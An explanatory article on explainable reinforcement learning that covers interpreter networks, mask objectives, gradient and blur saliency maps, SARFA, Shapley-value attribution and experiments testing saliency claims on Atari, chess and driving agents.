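# Explaining trained reinforcement learning agents with a second learning procedure

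## Trained agents, frozen policies and the idea of a second learner

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to make a series of decisions by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards. These agents play video games, drive simulated cars and control robots. Most choose their actions with a deep neural network, and a person who inspects the network's parameters learns almost nothing about why, for example, a simulated car swerved. Explainable reinforcement learning is the field that tries to explain such behavior. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers in the field and sorts them by what they explain: the agent's overall behavior, a particular sequence of events, or a single action.

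Some methods use a second learner to explain a trained agent. Researchers freeze the agent, so that its parameters no longer change, and then train another system to produce an explanation, such as a picture of the parts of the screen the agent relied on or a ranking of the moments that decided a game. The frozen agent is called the *target agent* and the second system the *interpreter*. Often the interpreter also has to learn by reinforcement, because its objective can't be differentiated with respect to its parameters.

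### The basic vocabulary, with Pong as the example

In the Atari game Pong, two paddles knock a ball back and forth. The agent controls the right paddle and a built-in program controls the left. According to the *Pong* page in the Farama Foundation's documentation for the standard Atari test software, each colour frame is an array of 210 × 160 × 3 whole numbers between 0 and 255, or 100,800 in all. In response, the agent chooses one of six joystick commands. It gains a point when the ball passes the opponent's paddle and loses one when the ball passes its own.

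The *state*, written $s$, is the information the agent has at one step. A single frame of Pong does not show which way the ball is moving, so researchers usually supply several frames at once. In *Self-Supervised Discovering of Interpretable Features for Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2020) give their Atari agents four stacked greyscale frames of 84 × 84 pixels. The *action*, $a$, is the command the agent picks. The *policy*, $\pi(a \mid s)$, is the rule that maps a state to an action or to probabilities over actions, for instance "up" with probability 0.90. The *reward*, $r$, is the number the agent receives after each action. In Pong it is +1 when the agent scores, −1 when its opponent scores and 0 at every other step.

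Because rewards can arrive late, the agent learns to maximise a sum of them. The *discounted return* from step $t$ is

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the agent hits a winning shot and the point arrives 20 steps later. With $\gamma = 0.99$, that point adds $0.99^{20} \approx 0.82$ to the return at the moment of the shot. Whatever the agent did with its paddle during those 20 steps made no difference to the point. The step that brings the reward is therefore often not the step that earned it, which is a difficulty for anyone who wants to explain a game as well as for the agent that has to learn it.

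The *value function*, $V^\pi(s)$, is the agent's expected return if it starts in state $s$ and follows its policy. It is high when the ball is flying towards a corner the opponent cannot reach. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) pairs it with the action-value, $Q^\pi(s,a)$, which is the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$ and then follows its policy. The difference between the two, $A = Q - V$, is the *advantage* of the action. If a state has a value of 0.10 and moving up in that state has an action-value of 0.40, moving up has an advantage of 0.30.

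Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is used to train many of the agents that interpreters study, and some of the interpreters themselves. PPO, described in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), lets the agent play for a while, estimates the advantage of each action it took, and adjusts the network to make actions with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. A big adjustment based on one batch of play can ruin a policy, so PPO limits the step. Let $\rho$ be the new probability of an action divided by its old probability, and $A$ its estimated advantage. PPO maximises the average of $\min(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A)$, where "clip" keeps $\rho$ within the given range and $\epsilon$ is typically 0.2. If the old policy moved up with probability 0.50 and the advantage was positive, raising that probability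 above 0.60 in that round doesn't increase the objective further. Taking the minimum keeps the full penalty for a change in the wrong direction. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, the version without any limit averaged −0.39 and the clipped version 0.82. In Pong, where the first side to 21 points wins, PPO agents finished training with a mean score of 20.7.

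### Explaining after training, or building something readable

An agent that scores 20.7 wins nearly every point, but it could be following the ball, watching the other paddle or exploiting some quirk of the screen. The difference matters as soon as conditions change. *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)* (Bekkemoen, 2023) gives a general reason for wanting explanations: the return that an agent maximises in training may leave out drawbacks that appear only in use, because nobody could express them as a formula.

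One remedy is to make the policy readable from the start. The designer requires it to be a decision tree, a list of rules, an equation or a short program, so that a person can read decisions directly from it. Saulières counts 54 works that learn a readable policy directly. Another 34 train a readable substitute to imitate an opaque policy, which again raises the question of how good the imitation is. Bekkemoen notes that some problems need a more flexible function than a person can read. Designing the policy to be readable also comes too late for anyone who already has a trained agent. Shi and colleagues raise the same objection to agents with built-in attention layers, which show which parts of the input the network attends to but have to be part of its structure before training.

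*Post hoc* explanation, which takes place after training, leaves the agent unchanged and so cannot reduce its performance. But the explanation is separate from the agent's policy, so unlike a policy that is itself readable, it can be wrong about the agent and needs to be tested. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2017), a paper on image classifiers, proposes treating an explanation as a rule that predicts how the black box will respond to certain inputs, such as "Rotating the picture does not change the answer". The rule's error rate then measures its faithfulness. The general argument for a second learner is that once this error can be measured, a learning algorithm can search a large pool of candidate explanations for one whose error is small. *Fidelity*, the agreement between an explanation and the target agent's real behaviour, is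 therefore always relative to the chosen test.

### What the interpreter maximises

Many interpreters explain by selection. They keep part of an input, or part of an episode, and hide the rest. For an input the usual tool is a *mask* $m$, an array of numbers between 0 and 1 that multiplies the state pixel by pixel, so that 1 leaves a pixel alone and 0 blacks it out. These interpreters share an objective:

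$$\max_m \; \big[\text{what is preserved under } m\big] \;-\; \alpha \cdot \big[\text{how much } m \text{ shows}\big]$$

The positive number $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty for showing more of the input. Fong and Vedaldi called their version the "preservation game", in which the goal is to find the smallest part of an image that keeps the classifier's score for a class such as "robin" high. In reinforcement learning, methods can preserve different quantities. SSINet, by Shi and colleagues, preserves the target agent's actions (*action matching*). RL-in-RL, described by Yang, Wang and colleagues in *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), preserves the agent's rewards (*reward matching*). Both methods measure how much the mask shows by adding up its values.

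An invented example shows why the second term is needed. The target agent sees the whole Pong screen and moves up with probability 0.90. An interpreter can show or hide each of four patches: the ball, the agent's own paddle, the opponent's paddle and the scoreboard. Its score is minus the change in that probability, minus $\alpha$ for each patch it shows. The best score in each column is in bold.

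| Patches shown | Probability of "up" | Score, α = 0 | Score, α = 0.1 | Score, α = 0.2 | Score, α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.90 | **0** | −0.40 | −0.80 | −1.60 |
| Ball and both paddles | 0.89 | −0.01 | −0.31 | −0.61 | −1.21 |
| Ball and own paddle | 0.87 | −0.03 | **−0.23** | −0.43 | −0.83 |
| Ball | 0.70 | −0.20 | −0.30 | **−0.40** | −0.60 |
| Nothing | 0.35 | −0.55 | −0.55 | −0.55 | **−0.55** |

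If the interpreter is not penalised for showing features, the best mask hides nothing. The agent behaves exactly as before and the interpreter gets its full reward, but every pixel has the maximum importance of 1, so the reader cannot tell which features matter. Yang and colleagues call this attention degradation. An interpreter that selects moments has the same problem, because hiding no steps leaves the episode's return unchanged.

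The other columns show that the same agent in the same state gets three different explanations as $\alpha$ rises, and at 0.4 the explanation is a blank screen. Nothing in the agent determines which value of $\alpha$ is right. Shi and colleagues train masks at several values and treat the features that remain at high $\alpha$ as more important. For image classifiers, *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) avoids the trade-off that $\alpha$ sets. It fixes the mask's area, finds the mask of that area with the strongest response from the network, and then looks for the smallest area whose response still reaches a set level. That level is also arbitrary, but it is easier to interpret than $\alpha$.

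There are also different ways to hide part of an image. Fong and Vedaldi compared three: a constant colour, random noise and blur. They found that a mask trained without further constraints tends to exploit quirks of the network. It may contain sharp, unnatural patterns that disrupt the classifier's output but leave the object in view. To counter this, they shifted the mask at random during training and favoured smooth, simple shapes.

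### When gradient descent is enough

Gradient descent is the usual way to train a network. The training program calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the error, then moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the error. This requires an unbroken chain of derivatives from the error back to the parameters.

Action matching has such a chain. The interpreter's parameters $\theta$ determine the mask, the mask determines the masked state $\tilde{s} = m \cdot s$, the frozen policy turns $\tilde{s}$ into an action, and the error is the distance between that action and the original one:

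$$\frac{\partial\,\text{error}}{\partial \theta} \;=\; \frac{\partial\,\text{error}}{\partial \pi}\cdot\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial \tilde{s}}\cdot\frac{\partial \tilde{s}}{\partial m}\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial \theta}$$

Every factor exists even though the policy is frozen. Freezing only stops the training program from updating the policy's parameters, and the derivative still passes through them to the mask. SSINet therefore needs no reinforcement learning, even though reinforcement learning produced the agent it explains. The third factor, the derivative of $m \cdot s$ with respect to $m$, is $s$, which is zero for a black pixel, so the mask cannot learn from black objects. In the Atari game Tennis, the feature that mattered was black, and Shi and colleagues had to add a small value to each pixel to make their method work.

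Reward matching breaks the chain of derivatives because the environment stands between the action and the reward, and a game program returns a number without a derivative. In Pong, raising the probability of "up" from 0.90 to 0.91 does not change the points unless the agent actually takes a different action, and then the outcome may jump from −1 to +1. In a driving simulator, the steering angle varies smoothly and the reward may too, but the reward function is still a black box to the interpreter, as Yang and colleagues point out.

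Reinforcement learning gets by without the missing derivative. Suppose the interpreter picks an option $x$ with probability $p_\theta(x)$ and then receives a score $f(x)$. Its average score is $\sum_x p_\theta(x) f(x)$. Since $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$, the gradient of that average is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[f(x)] = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x)\big]$$

The right-hand side uses $f$ only as a number that the interpreter receives after it acts. For example, an interpreter might show the opponent's paddle with probability $p = 0.5$ and score −0.1 when it does and 0 when it does not. Its average score is $-0.1p$, so the true slope is −0.1. The formula gives $-0.1 \times 1/0.5 = -0.2$ when the interpreter shows the paddle and 0 when it does not, and these average to −0.1. No single try gives the right slope, and this noise is why this kind of learning needs so many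 samples. Yang and colleagues train their interpreter with PPO, which refines the same estimate.

The gradient can be unavailable for other reasons. *StateMask* is a method for finding the steps that matter most to the agent's final reward. According to *RICE* (2024), a later method that builds on it, a mask network determines at each step whether to keep the agent's action or replace it with a random one. This is a yes-or-no choice, and its effect on the total reward may appear only much later. When the aim is to help a person predict the agent, the person's guess replaces the environment's reward, and it has no derivative either.

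### Four kinds of output

Cheng and colleagues separate methods that identify features of the agent's input from methods that identify critical states in an episode. The first group includes SSINet, RL-in-RL and VisionMask, which comes from *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024). Interpreters can also produce whole scenarios or sentences, and the natural way to judge these is by what a reader can do with them.

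| Output | What the interpreter's training rewards |
|---|---|
| Regions of the input (SSINet, RL-in-RL, VisionMask) | SSINet: the same action from a small visible part of the input. RL-in-RL: the same reward from a small visible part. VisionMask: a separate map for each action, which sets the chosen action apart from the alternatives. |
| Moments in an episode (StateMask) | An unchanged final reward even though random actions replace the agent's own at some steps. |
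| Scenarios | Better predictions of the target agent's behaviour by someone who has seen the scenario. |
| Sentences | A reader's success at working out from the sentence what the target agent does. |

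## Computing importance directly from the agent: saliency maps and attribution

A researcher can find out which parts of the screen an agent relied on by training an interpreter or by calculating the answer directly from the agent. For example, they can calculate it by altering part of the input, running the frozen policy again and measuring how much its output changes. *Attribution methods* divide responsibility for an output among the parts of the input. When the input is an image, the result is usually a *saliency map*, which colours each part of the image by how much it matters.

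Computing a saliency map directly from the agent avoids the errors that a second trained model could add to the explanation. The same agent and frame always give the same map, whereas two interpreters trained from different random starting points may disagree. A user can also examine a single odd decision without first collecting thousands of frames to train on. Some of these methods need only the agent's outputs, so they can work on agents that aren't differentiable. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) applied its method to one such agent, Stockfish, a chess program that searches through possible moves.

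### Gradients

The cheapest attribution method takes the derivative of an action's score with respect to each pixel:

$$S_i = \left|\frac{\partial f_a(s)}{\partial s_i}\right|$$

Here $f_a(s)$ is the score the network gives to action $a$, and $s_i$ is the brightness of pixel $i$. One backward pass through the network gives the value for every pixel. SSINet uses this kind of derivative to train its mask, while gradient saliency displays it directly.

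The derivative describes only the effect of very small changes. Suppose the score for "up" in Pong is $\min(2x, 1)$, where $x$ is the brightness of the ball. At full brightness, $x = 1$, the derivative is zero, so the ball gets no saliency. Yet blacking out the ball would lower the score from 1 to 0.

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, also object to using the gradient because it gives the direction in which the output changes fastest, which may be a scatter of faint brightness changes that would never appear in a game. They found gradient maps of Atari agents generally poor, and proposed altering the image in a visually meaningful way.

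### Blurring a patch

Their method blurs one small patch of the frame at a time. A grey square would hide the patch too, but it would also add edges and a colour that were not there before. Let $I$ be the frame, $A$ a blurred copy of it, and $M$ an array that is close to 1 around pixel $(i,j)$ and fades to 0 further away. With $\odot$ for pixel-by-pixel multiplication, the altered frame is

$$I' = I \odot (1 - M) + A \odot M$$

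If the ball is in the patch, the blur smears it out and makes its position uncertain. The saliency of the patch is half the squared change in the policy's raw action scores $u$, the numbers that the network turns into probabilities in its last step:

$$S(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert u(I) - u(I') \rVert^2$$

If blurring the ball changes the scores of three actions from (2.0, 0.5, 0) to (1.0, 0.5, 0), the ball's saliency is 0.5. The same calculation on the agent's value estimate gives a second map. Greydanus and colleagues tested every fifth pixel in each direction of an 80 × 80 frame, so each map needs 256 blurred frames.

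One of Greydanus and colleagues' agents beat the built-in Pong opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. After watching it play, they thought it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed high. However, as the ball approached, the saliency maps highlighted the agent's own paddle and little else, not even the ball. They concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that works because the game is deterministic, but they did not check this by changing the opponent.

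They have better evidence from an experiment in which they knew the answer beforehand. They added "hint pixels" to the top of each frame that showed which move a strong player would make, and trained agents to predict that move. Control agents saw random hint pixels and had to use the rest of the screen. The researchers could not tell the two kinds of agent apart by watching them play, but the maps showed a clear difference in all three games. The researchers then showed 31 students videos of one agent of each kind playing Breakout, a game in which a paddle bounces a ball at a wall of bricks. The share of students who picked the control agent as the one with the more robust strategy rose from 35.5% without maps to 58.1% with them. Every student saw the plain videos first, so some of the gain could come from a second viewing. Hint pixels are also an easy case, because nothing else happens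 in that part of the screen.

### Keeping only what concerns the chosen action

A blur can change the scores of actions the agent did not choose, and the formula counts those changes too. Puri and colleagues illustrate the problem with a chess position in which White has a strong bishop move. White's queen has no part in the tactic, but removing it makes White's position worse whatever White plays, so earlier methods mark it as important. They also mark a black pawn whose removal improves a different move and leaves the value of the chosen one unchanged.

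SARFA, the method that Puri and colleagues propose, corrects for both. It first converts the action-values into shares that add up to 1:

$$P(s,\hat a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}}, \qquad \Delta p = P(s,\hat a) - P(s',\hat a)$$

where $\hat a$ is the chosen action and $s'$ is the state after the removal. If every action loses the same amount of value, the shares don't move and $\Delta p$ is zero. SARFA then leaves out the chosen action, computes the shares of the remaining ones before and after, and measures how far these differ with the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The final score combines the two parts in a harmonic mean, which is low when either part is low:

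$$K = \frac{1}{1+D}, \qquad S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

The table shows three scores computed from invented numbers. The agent chooses move A, and before any removal, moves A, B and C have values 2, 1 and 1. The third column gives the score that Iyer and colleagues used in an earlier method, and the fourth applies the squared-change formula to the three values.

| Piece removed | New values of A, B, C | Fall in A's value | Half the squared change | SARFA |
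|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen (all moves get worse) | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Knight (only A gets worse) | 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.59 |
| Pawn (only B gets better) | 2, 3, 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.46 |

SARFA reduces the queen's score to zero, but the pawn keeps most of its score. When B improves, A's share falls even though A's value does not, and the factor $K$ only lowers the pawn's score from 0.50 to 0.46. It isn't obvious that the pawn should score zero, though, because in this example it is the reason the agent prefers A to B, and a person asking "why not B?" would want to know that.

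Puri and colleagues tested the maps with 40 chess players, who each tried to solve 15 puzzles. Players solved 56.7% of puzzles without a map and 72.4% with SARFA, but only 40.8% with the maps of Greydanus and colleagues and 24.6% with those of Iyer and colleagues. Puri and colleagues write that this last kind was marginally better than no map, but the figures they report show the opposite. In a second test, three expert players judged which pieces mattered in 100 puzzles, and SARFA's maps matched their judgments best. Both tests measure whether a map highlights the right pieces for solving the puzzle, so an accurate map of an agent that found the right move for a strange reason would fail them.

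SARFA removes one piece at a time, and Puri and colleagues acknowledge that this ignores how features depend on each other. If two pieces guard the same square, removing either one alone may change nothing, so both score zero.

### Sharing the credit: Shapley values

Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, deal with this by testing every combination of features. The players in a game join one after another, and each gets credit for what it adds on arrival. A player's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders. For $n$ features and a function $v(C)$ that gives the result when only the features in the set $C$ are known, the value of feature $i$ is

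$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\big]$$

where $F$ is the set of all features. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $C$ arrive before $i$.

The Pong agent from the previous section can serve as an example, with the scoreboard hidden throughout. The earlier table gives four of the eight probabilities of "up": 0.35 with nothing visible, 0.70 with only the ball, 0.87 with the ball and the agent's paddle, and 0.89 with the ball and both paddles. The other four are 0.41 with only the agent's paddle, 0.35 with only the opponent's, 0.72 with the ball and the opponent's paddle, and 0.41 with both paddles but no ball.

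| Order of arrival | Ball adds | Own paddle adds | Opponent's paddle adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, own, opponent's | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Ball, opponent's, own | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Own, ball, opponent's | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Own, opponent's, ball | 0.48 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Opponent's, ball, own | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Opponent's, own, ball | 0.48 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **0.415** | **0.115** | **0.010** |

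The three values add up to 0.54, exactly the difference between 0.89 and 0.35. Removing one feature at a time from the full set would give 0.48, 0.17 and 0.02, which add up to 0.67, because that method counts the joint contribution of the ball and the paddle twice.

Shapley values are the only way of sharing credit that satisfies all four conditions set out in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025). The credits must add up to the whole effect. Features that always contribute equally must get equal credit, and a feature that never contributes must get none. When two games are combined with weights, their credits must combine with the same weights.

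The conditions leave open what $v$ should measure and what a policy does when it can't see a feature. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, answer both questions with a framework called SVERL. For a hidden feature, they average the policy over the states the agent actually visits that match the visible features:

$$\pi_C(a \mid s) = \sum_{s'} p^\pi(s' \mid s_C)\,\pi(a \mid s')$$

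Here $s_C$ is the visible part of the state, and $p^\pi(s' \mid s_C)$ is how often the agent is in state $s'$ when it sees that part. Earlier researchers used a standard software package that treats features as independent, so it can combine them into states that never occur.

The function $v$ can be the probability of an action, the agent's estimate of its return, or the return it actually earns. The estimate can mislead. In one of their examples, an agent on a grid of two rows and two columns should always move north. Moving north is worth 8 from the lower row and 9 from the upper row, which is a step closer to the goal. An observer who doesn't know the agent's position predicts 8.5. Learning that the agent is in the lower row lowers the prediction to 8, so the vertical coordinate gets a Shapley value of −0.5. But the agent would go north whether or not it knew the coordinate, so its actual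 return would be the same.

The first and third candidates can disagree as well. Suppose an agent turns left at a junction when it sees a road sign and right otherwise, and both routes are equally short. The sign gets a lot of credit for the action but none for the return. To measure how a feature affects the return, Beechey and colleagues let the agent act on partial information in the state they want to explain and on full information everywhere else. In a taxi game, they found that knowing the destination lowered the return while the passenger was still waiting. An agent that knows the destination but not the passenger's location is more likely to drive to the destination too early.

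Computing Shapley values exactly requires an average over states for each of the $2^n$ combinations of $n$ features. For the 256 patches of a blurred Atari frame, that is about $10^{77}$ combinations. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore train networks to estimate the values. One network takes a state with some features hidden and learns to predict the full policy's action probabilities. Different states can look the same once features are hidden, so the network learns the average of the policy's probabilities over those states, which is the $\pi_C$ that the formula needs. A second network learns to output the Shapley values themselves. Explaining the return requires another network, which estimates the agent's return when it acts on partial information.

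Beechey and Şimşek prove that their method for explaining actions gives exact values if the networks are flexible enough and training finds the best possible solution. Real training does not guarantee this. The argument for avoiding a second learner therefore holds for gradients and blurring, but it holds for Shapley values only when the problem is small.

### Editing the game to test the story

Even a saliency map without any training error needs interpretation. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) examines 46 claims that researchers made using saliency maps of game-playing agents, collected from 11 papers in a set of 90. In all 46, the researchers took the highlighted areas to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they went on to explain its behaviour. Only three claims came with further experimental evidence. Some of the 46 were impossible to test, such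 as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

Atrey and colleagues wanted claims that an experiment could refute, of the form "if this object is salient, the agent has learned this representation, which produces this behaviour." They tested three such claims with Toybox, a set of rewritten Atari games in which a researcher can move objects and change the score. The game draws the altered situation itself, so the agent sees a normal frame rather than a partly blurred one. They trained agents on two games and made gradient maps, blur maps and maps made by masking whole objects.

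The first claim came from Breakout, where strong agents often dig a tunnel through the bricks so that the ball bounces around behind the wall. Saliency maps highlight the tunnel, which suggests that the agent aims at it. If so, the saliency should move with the tunnel. But when Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, the saliency on the tunnel became weaker to the left and stronger to the right. Moving the ball and paddle along with the bricks did not restore the pattern. The apparent response to tunnels therefore depended heavily on where the tunnel was on the screen.

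The other two claims concerned Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure, which suggested that the agent used it to guide its route. The researchers reset the score at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. These edits reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, but the score's saliency changed little. With object maps, the correlation between the change in saliency and the change in reward was between 0.04 and 0.27.

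The last claim was that the agent watches nearby enemies, because enemies seemed to become more salient as they came closer. In 1,000 frames of play, object maps showed no consistent relation between distance and saliency. Blur maps showed a weak relation in the expected direction, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32 for the five enemies. But when the researchers moved the enemies, the correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.13.

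These results cover only two games and one training algorithm, and they cast more doubt on the explanations people drew from the saliency maps than on the maps themselves. In Amidar, the maps correctly marked the score as important, since changing it hurt the agent's performance, but they could not show how the agent used the score or which change would do the most harm. Atrey and colleagues recommend keeping saliency maps for exploration, to suggest hypotheses that other experiments can test.

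Two good examples of this use come from Ms. Pac-Man. Greydanus and colleagues noticed that a weak agent's maps did not highlight the ghosts, so they checked the rewards and found that the agent lost nothing when a ghost caught it. The second example is one of the three tested claims in the survey. Annasamy and Sycara suspected from their maps that an agent had memorised its route, so they placed an extra pellet right next to it. The agent went past without eating the pellet.

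### Measuring saliency across training

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) designed the study in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* partly in response to this criticism. They summarise saliency as a number for each object instead of inspecting single maps. They follow this number through training and then compare it with behaviour. They call it attention, although it is unrelated to attention layers in a network.

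Their main saliency method is layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the network's output and distributes it backwards through the layers while keeping the total constant. For an object $o$, such as the ball, they compute

$$h(o) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\;\sum_{k \in S} R_k(x) \sum_{p \in o} R^{(k)}_p(x)$$

The set $X$ contains 50 frames with labelled objects. The set $S$ contains the units in the last hidden layer that together account for at least 90% of the output. $R_k$ is the contribution of unit $k$, and $R^{(k)}_p$ is the contribution of pixel $p$ to that unit. Because the frames stay the same throughout training, a change in $h$ must come from the agent. The method may assign too much saliency to a large or bright object, but it does so for every agent in the comparison.

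In Breakout, the researchers compared ten agents from each of four training algorithms. By the end of training, the bricks received about 60% of the attention in agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN, which learn action-values, and about 20% in agents trained with PPO and A2C, which learn a policy directly. When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward, while the PPO and A2C agents lost almost none. Changing the score display or the wall above the bricks made no difference to any group. The attention measure identified a weakness that the agents' scores did not reveal, although the two families of algorithm differ in many other ways that could also make one of them more fragile.

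Beylier and colleagues took 20 trained agents for each two-ball version of Pong and gave them 100 trials in which they could reach only one of the balls. The agents mostly went for the ball that had received more attention, even when the balls' colours were swapped. Agents that had trained with a second ball that earned them nothing still gave it some attention and sometimes played it.

A third experiment used a simulated human arm that had to press one of four buttons. The agents relied more on the sense of their own joints and muscles than on vision, and Beylier and colleagues suspected that they had overfitted to buttons that never moved. New agents trained with moving buttons paid more attention to the buttons. This fits the suspicion but does not confirm it, because Beylier and colleagues did not test the original agents on moved buttons.

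The main findings also held with gradient and blur maps. But someone has to choose beforehand which objects to label, and a list of objects leaves out relations such as the distance between the ball and paddle or the speed of the ball.

None of these experiments compares a map with the agent's computation, because nobody knows what that computation is. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) point out that Greydanus and colleagues could verify their maps only for the hint pixels, where they had planted the answer themselves. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* rebuilds the Atari console as a differentiable program that exactly reproduces the memory and screen of a reference emulator on 64 games. Researchers can use an attribution method to identify which byte of memory or joystick input produced a given pixel, then check the result against the known design of the machine. This tests the method on the console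 but doesn't make a network that learns to play on it any easier to understand.

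## Learning a mask that preserves the agent's actions

SARFA's difficulty with two chess pieces that guard the same square affects any method that hides one patch at a time. If a driving agent can steer by either a yellow line on its left or a white line on its right, both lines get low saliency, although the agent would leave the road if both were hidden. An interpreter that draws a mask over the whole frame has to leave at least one line visible, because it is scored on what the agent does with everything that remains. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* argues against patch-by-patch maps because an agent that sees only the regions they highlight may well choose a different action.

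Fong and Vedaldi also optimised whole masks, but they optimised a new one for each image. In *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, Dabkowski and Gal (2017) instead trained a network on 250,000 photographs to produce a mask for any image. Optimising a single mask usually takes more than 100 steps, while their network needs one forward pass and can process over 100 images a second. They also argue that the network's masks are better. A mask fitted to one image needs heavy smoothing to stop it from exploiting the classifier's quirks, and this smoothing makes it blurry. A network could also learn to exploit those quirks, but they found that it rarely does, because it would need tricks that work across many images.

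### SSINet step by step

SSINet, from March 2020, applies this idea to reinforcement learning. Shi and colleagues train it in two stages:

1. They train an agent with PPO. The agent has a feature extractor $f_e$, which turns the frame into a coarse grid of features, and a small action predictor $f_a$, which turns the grid into an action. The trained agent then plays, and they record 50,000 states with its actions.
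2. They freeze both parts and add a decoder $f_d$, which turns the grid of features back into a mask the size of the frame. Only the decoder learns in this stage.

For a state $s$, the mask and the masked state are

$$m = \sigma\big(f_d(f_e(s))\big), \qquad \tilde{s} = m \odot s$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes each value into the range from 0 to 1. The loss compares the frozen agent's actions in the two states and adds a penalty for the size of the mask:

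$$L = \sum_i \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi(\tilde{s}_i) - \pi(s_i) \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert m_i \rVert_1$$

The decoder learns by gradient descent, without any reinforcement learning, in 30 passes through the recorded data.

Reusing the agent's feature extractor speeds up training and reduces the risk of overfitting. It also makes the mask depend on the agent, since the decoder takes the agent's features as input.

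A mask's brightness is a poor measure of a pixel's importance, as a simplified case shows. Suppose that hiding a pixel adds $\tfrac{c}{2}(1-m)^2$ to the action error, where $c$ measures how much the pixel matters, and that each pixel's mask value $m$ can vary freely. The loss is lowest at $m = 1 - \alpha/c$, or at 0 if that number is negative. With $\alpha = 0.04$, a pixel with $c = 0.4$ gets a mask value of 0.90 and a pixel that matters ten times as much gets 0.99, so the two look almost the same. If $\alpha$ rises to 0.4, the first pixel's value drops to 0 and the second's falls only to 0.90.

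Shi and colleagues use this kind of comparison to rank features in Duckietown, a simulator in which a small robot car drives around a model town. The agent sees a 120 × 160 pixel colour image, sets its speed and steering angle, and earns reward for staying near the centre of the right-hand lane and facing along it. As $\alpha$ rose, the masks shrank towards the inner sides of the yellow centre line and the white edge line, and distant stretches of line dropped out before nearby ones. In the Atari game Tennis, the masks kept the players, the net and the ball.

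### Two measures of a mask, and failures on new roads

To put numbers on the quality of a mask, Shi and colleagues marked the "true" features of Duckietown frames by hand. They chose the right edge line and the dashed centre line and counted everything else as background. If $E$ is the area that the mask shows, $F$ the area of the true features and $B$ the background, the two measures are

$$\text{FOR} = \frac{|E \cap F|}{|F|}, \qquad \text{BER} = \frac{|B| - |B \cap E|}{|B|}$$

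The *feature overlapping rate* (FOR) is the share of the true features that the mask shows, and the *background elimination rate* (BER) is the share of the background that it hides. For example, in a frame where the true features cover 1,200 of 19,200 pixels, a mask that shows 900 of these and 1,800 background pixels has a FOR of 0.75 and a BER of 0.90. A mask that shows everything has a FOR of 1 and a BER of 0, and one that hides everything has the reverse.

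The researchers then trained masks for one agent at different values of $\alpha$ and let it drive with each mask on four maps. BER alone explained less than 9% of the variation in return on each map, FOR alone explained 27% to 55%, and their product explained 50% to 76%. The F1 score, which is also meant to balance two kinds of error, explained only 2% to 16%, so the result depends on how the measures are combined.

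The experiment changed only the agent's input, not the agent itself, although Shi and colleagues present it as evidence of how an agent's attention affects its performance. It does show that this agent drives best when it can see the lines and little else. As a test of explanations, the measures are biased because they treat the features a human driver would use as the "true" ones. If an agent steered by the trees, an accurate mask would show the trees and score badly.

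Shi and colleagues also used these measures to compare agents. Masked agents trained with PPO earned more reward on every map than those trained with SAC and TD3, two other reinforcement learning algorithms. The masks for the SAC and TD3 agents showed nearly all of the lines but also much of the background, and these agents drove less steadily. Shi and colleagues conclude that the background information harmed the agents' performance. That is plausible, but the algorithms differ in many other ways that could also explain the results.

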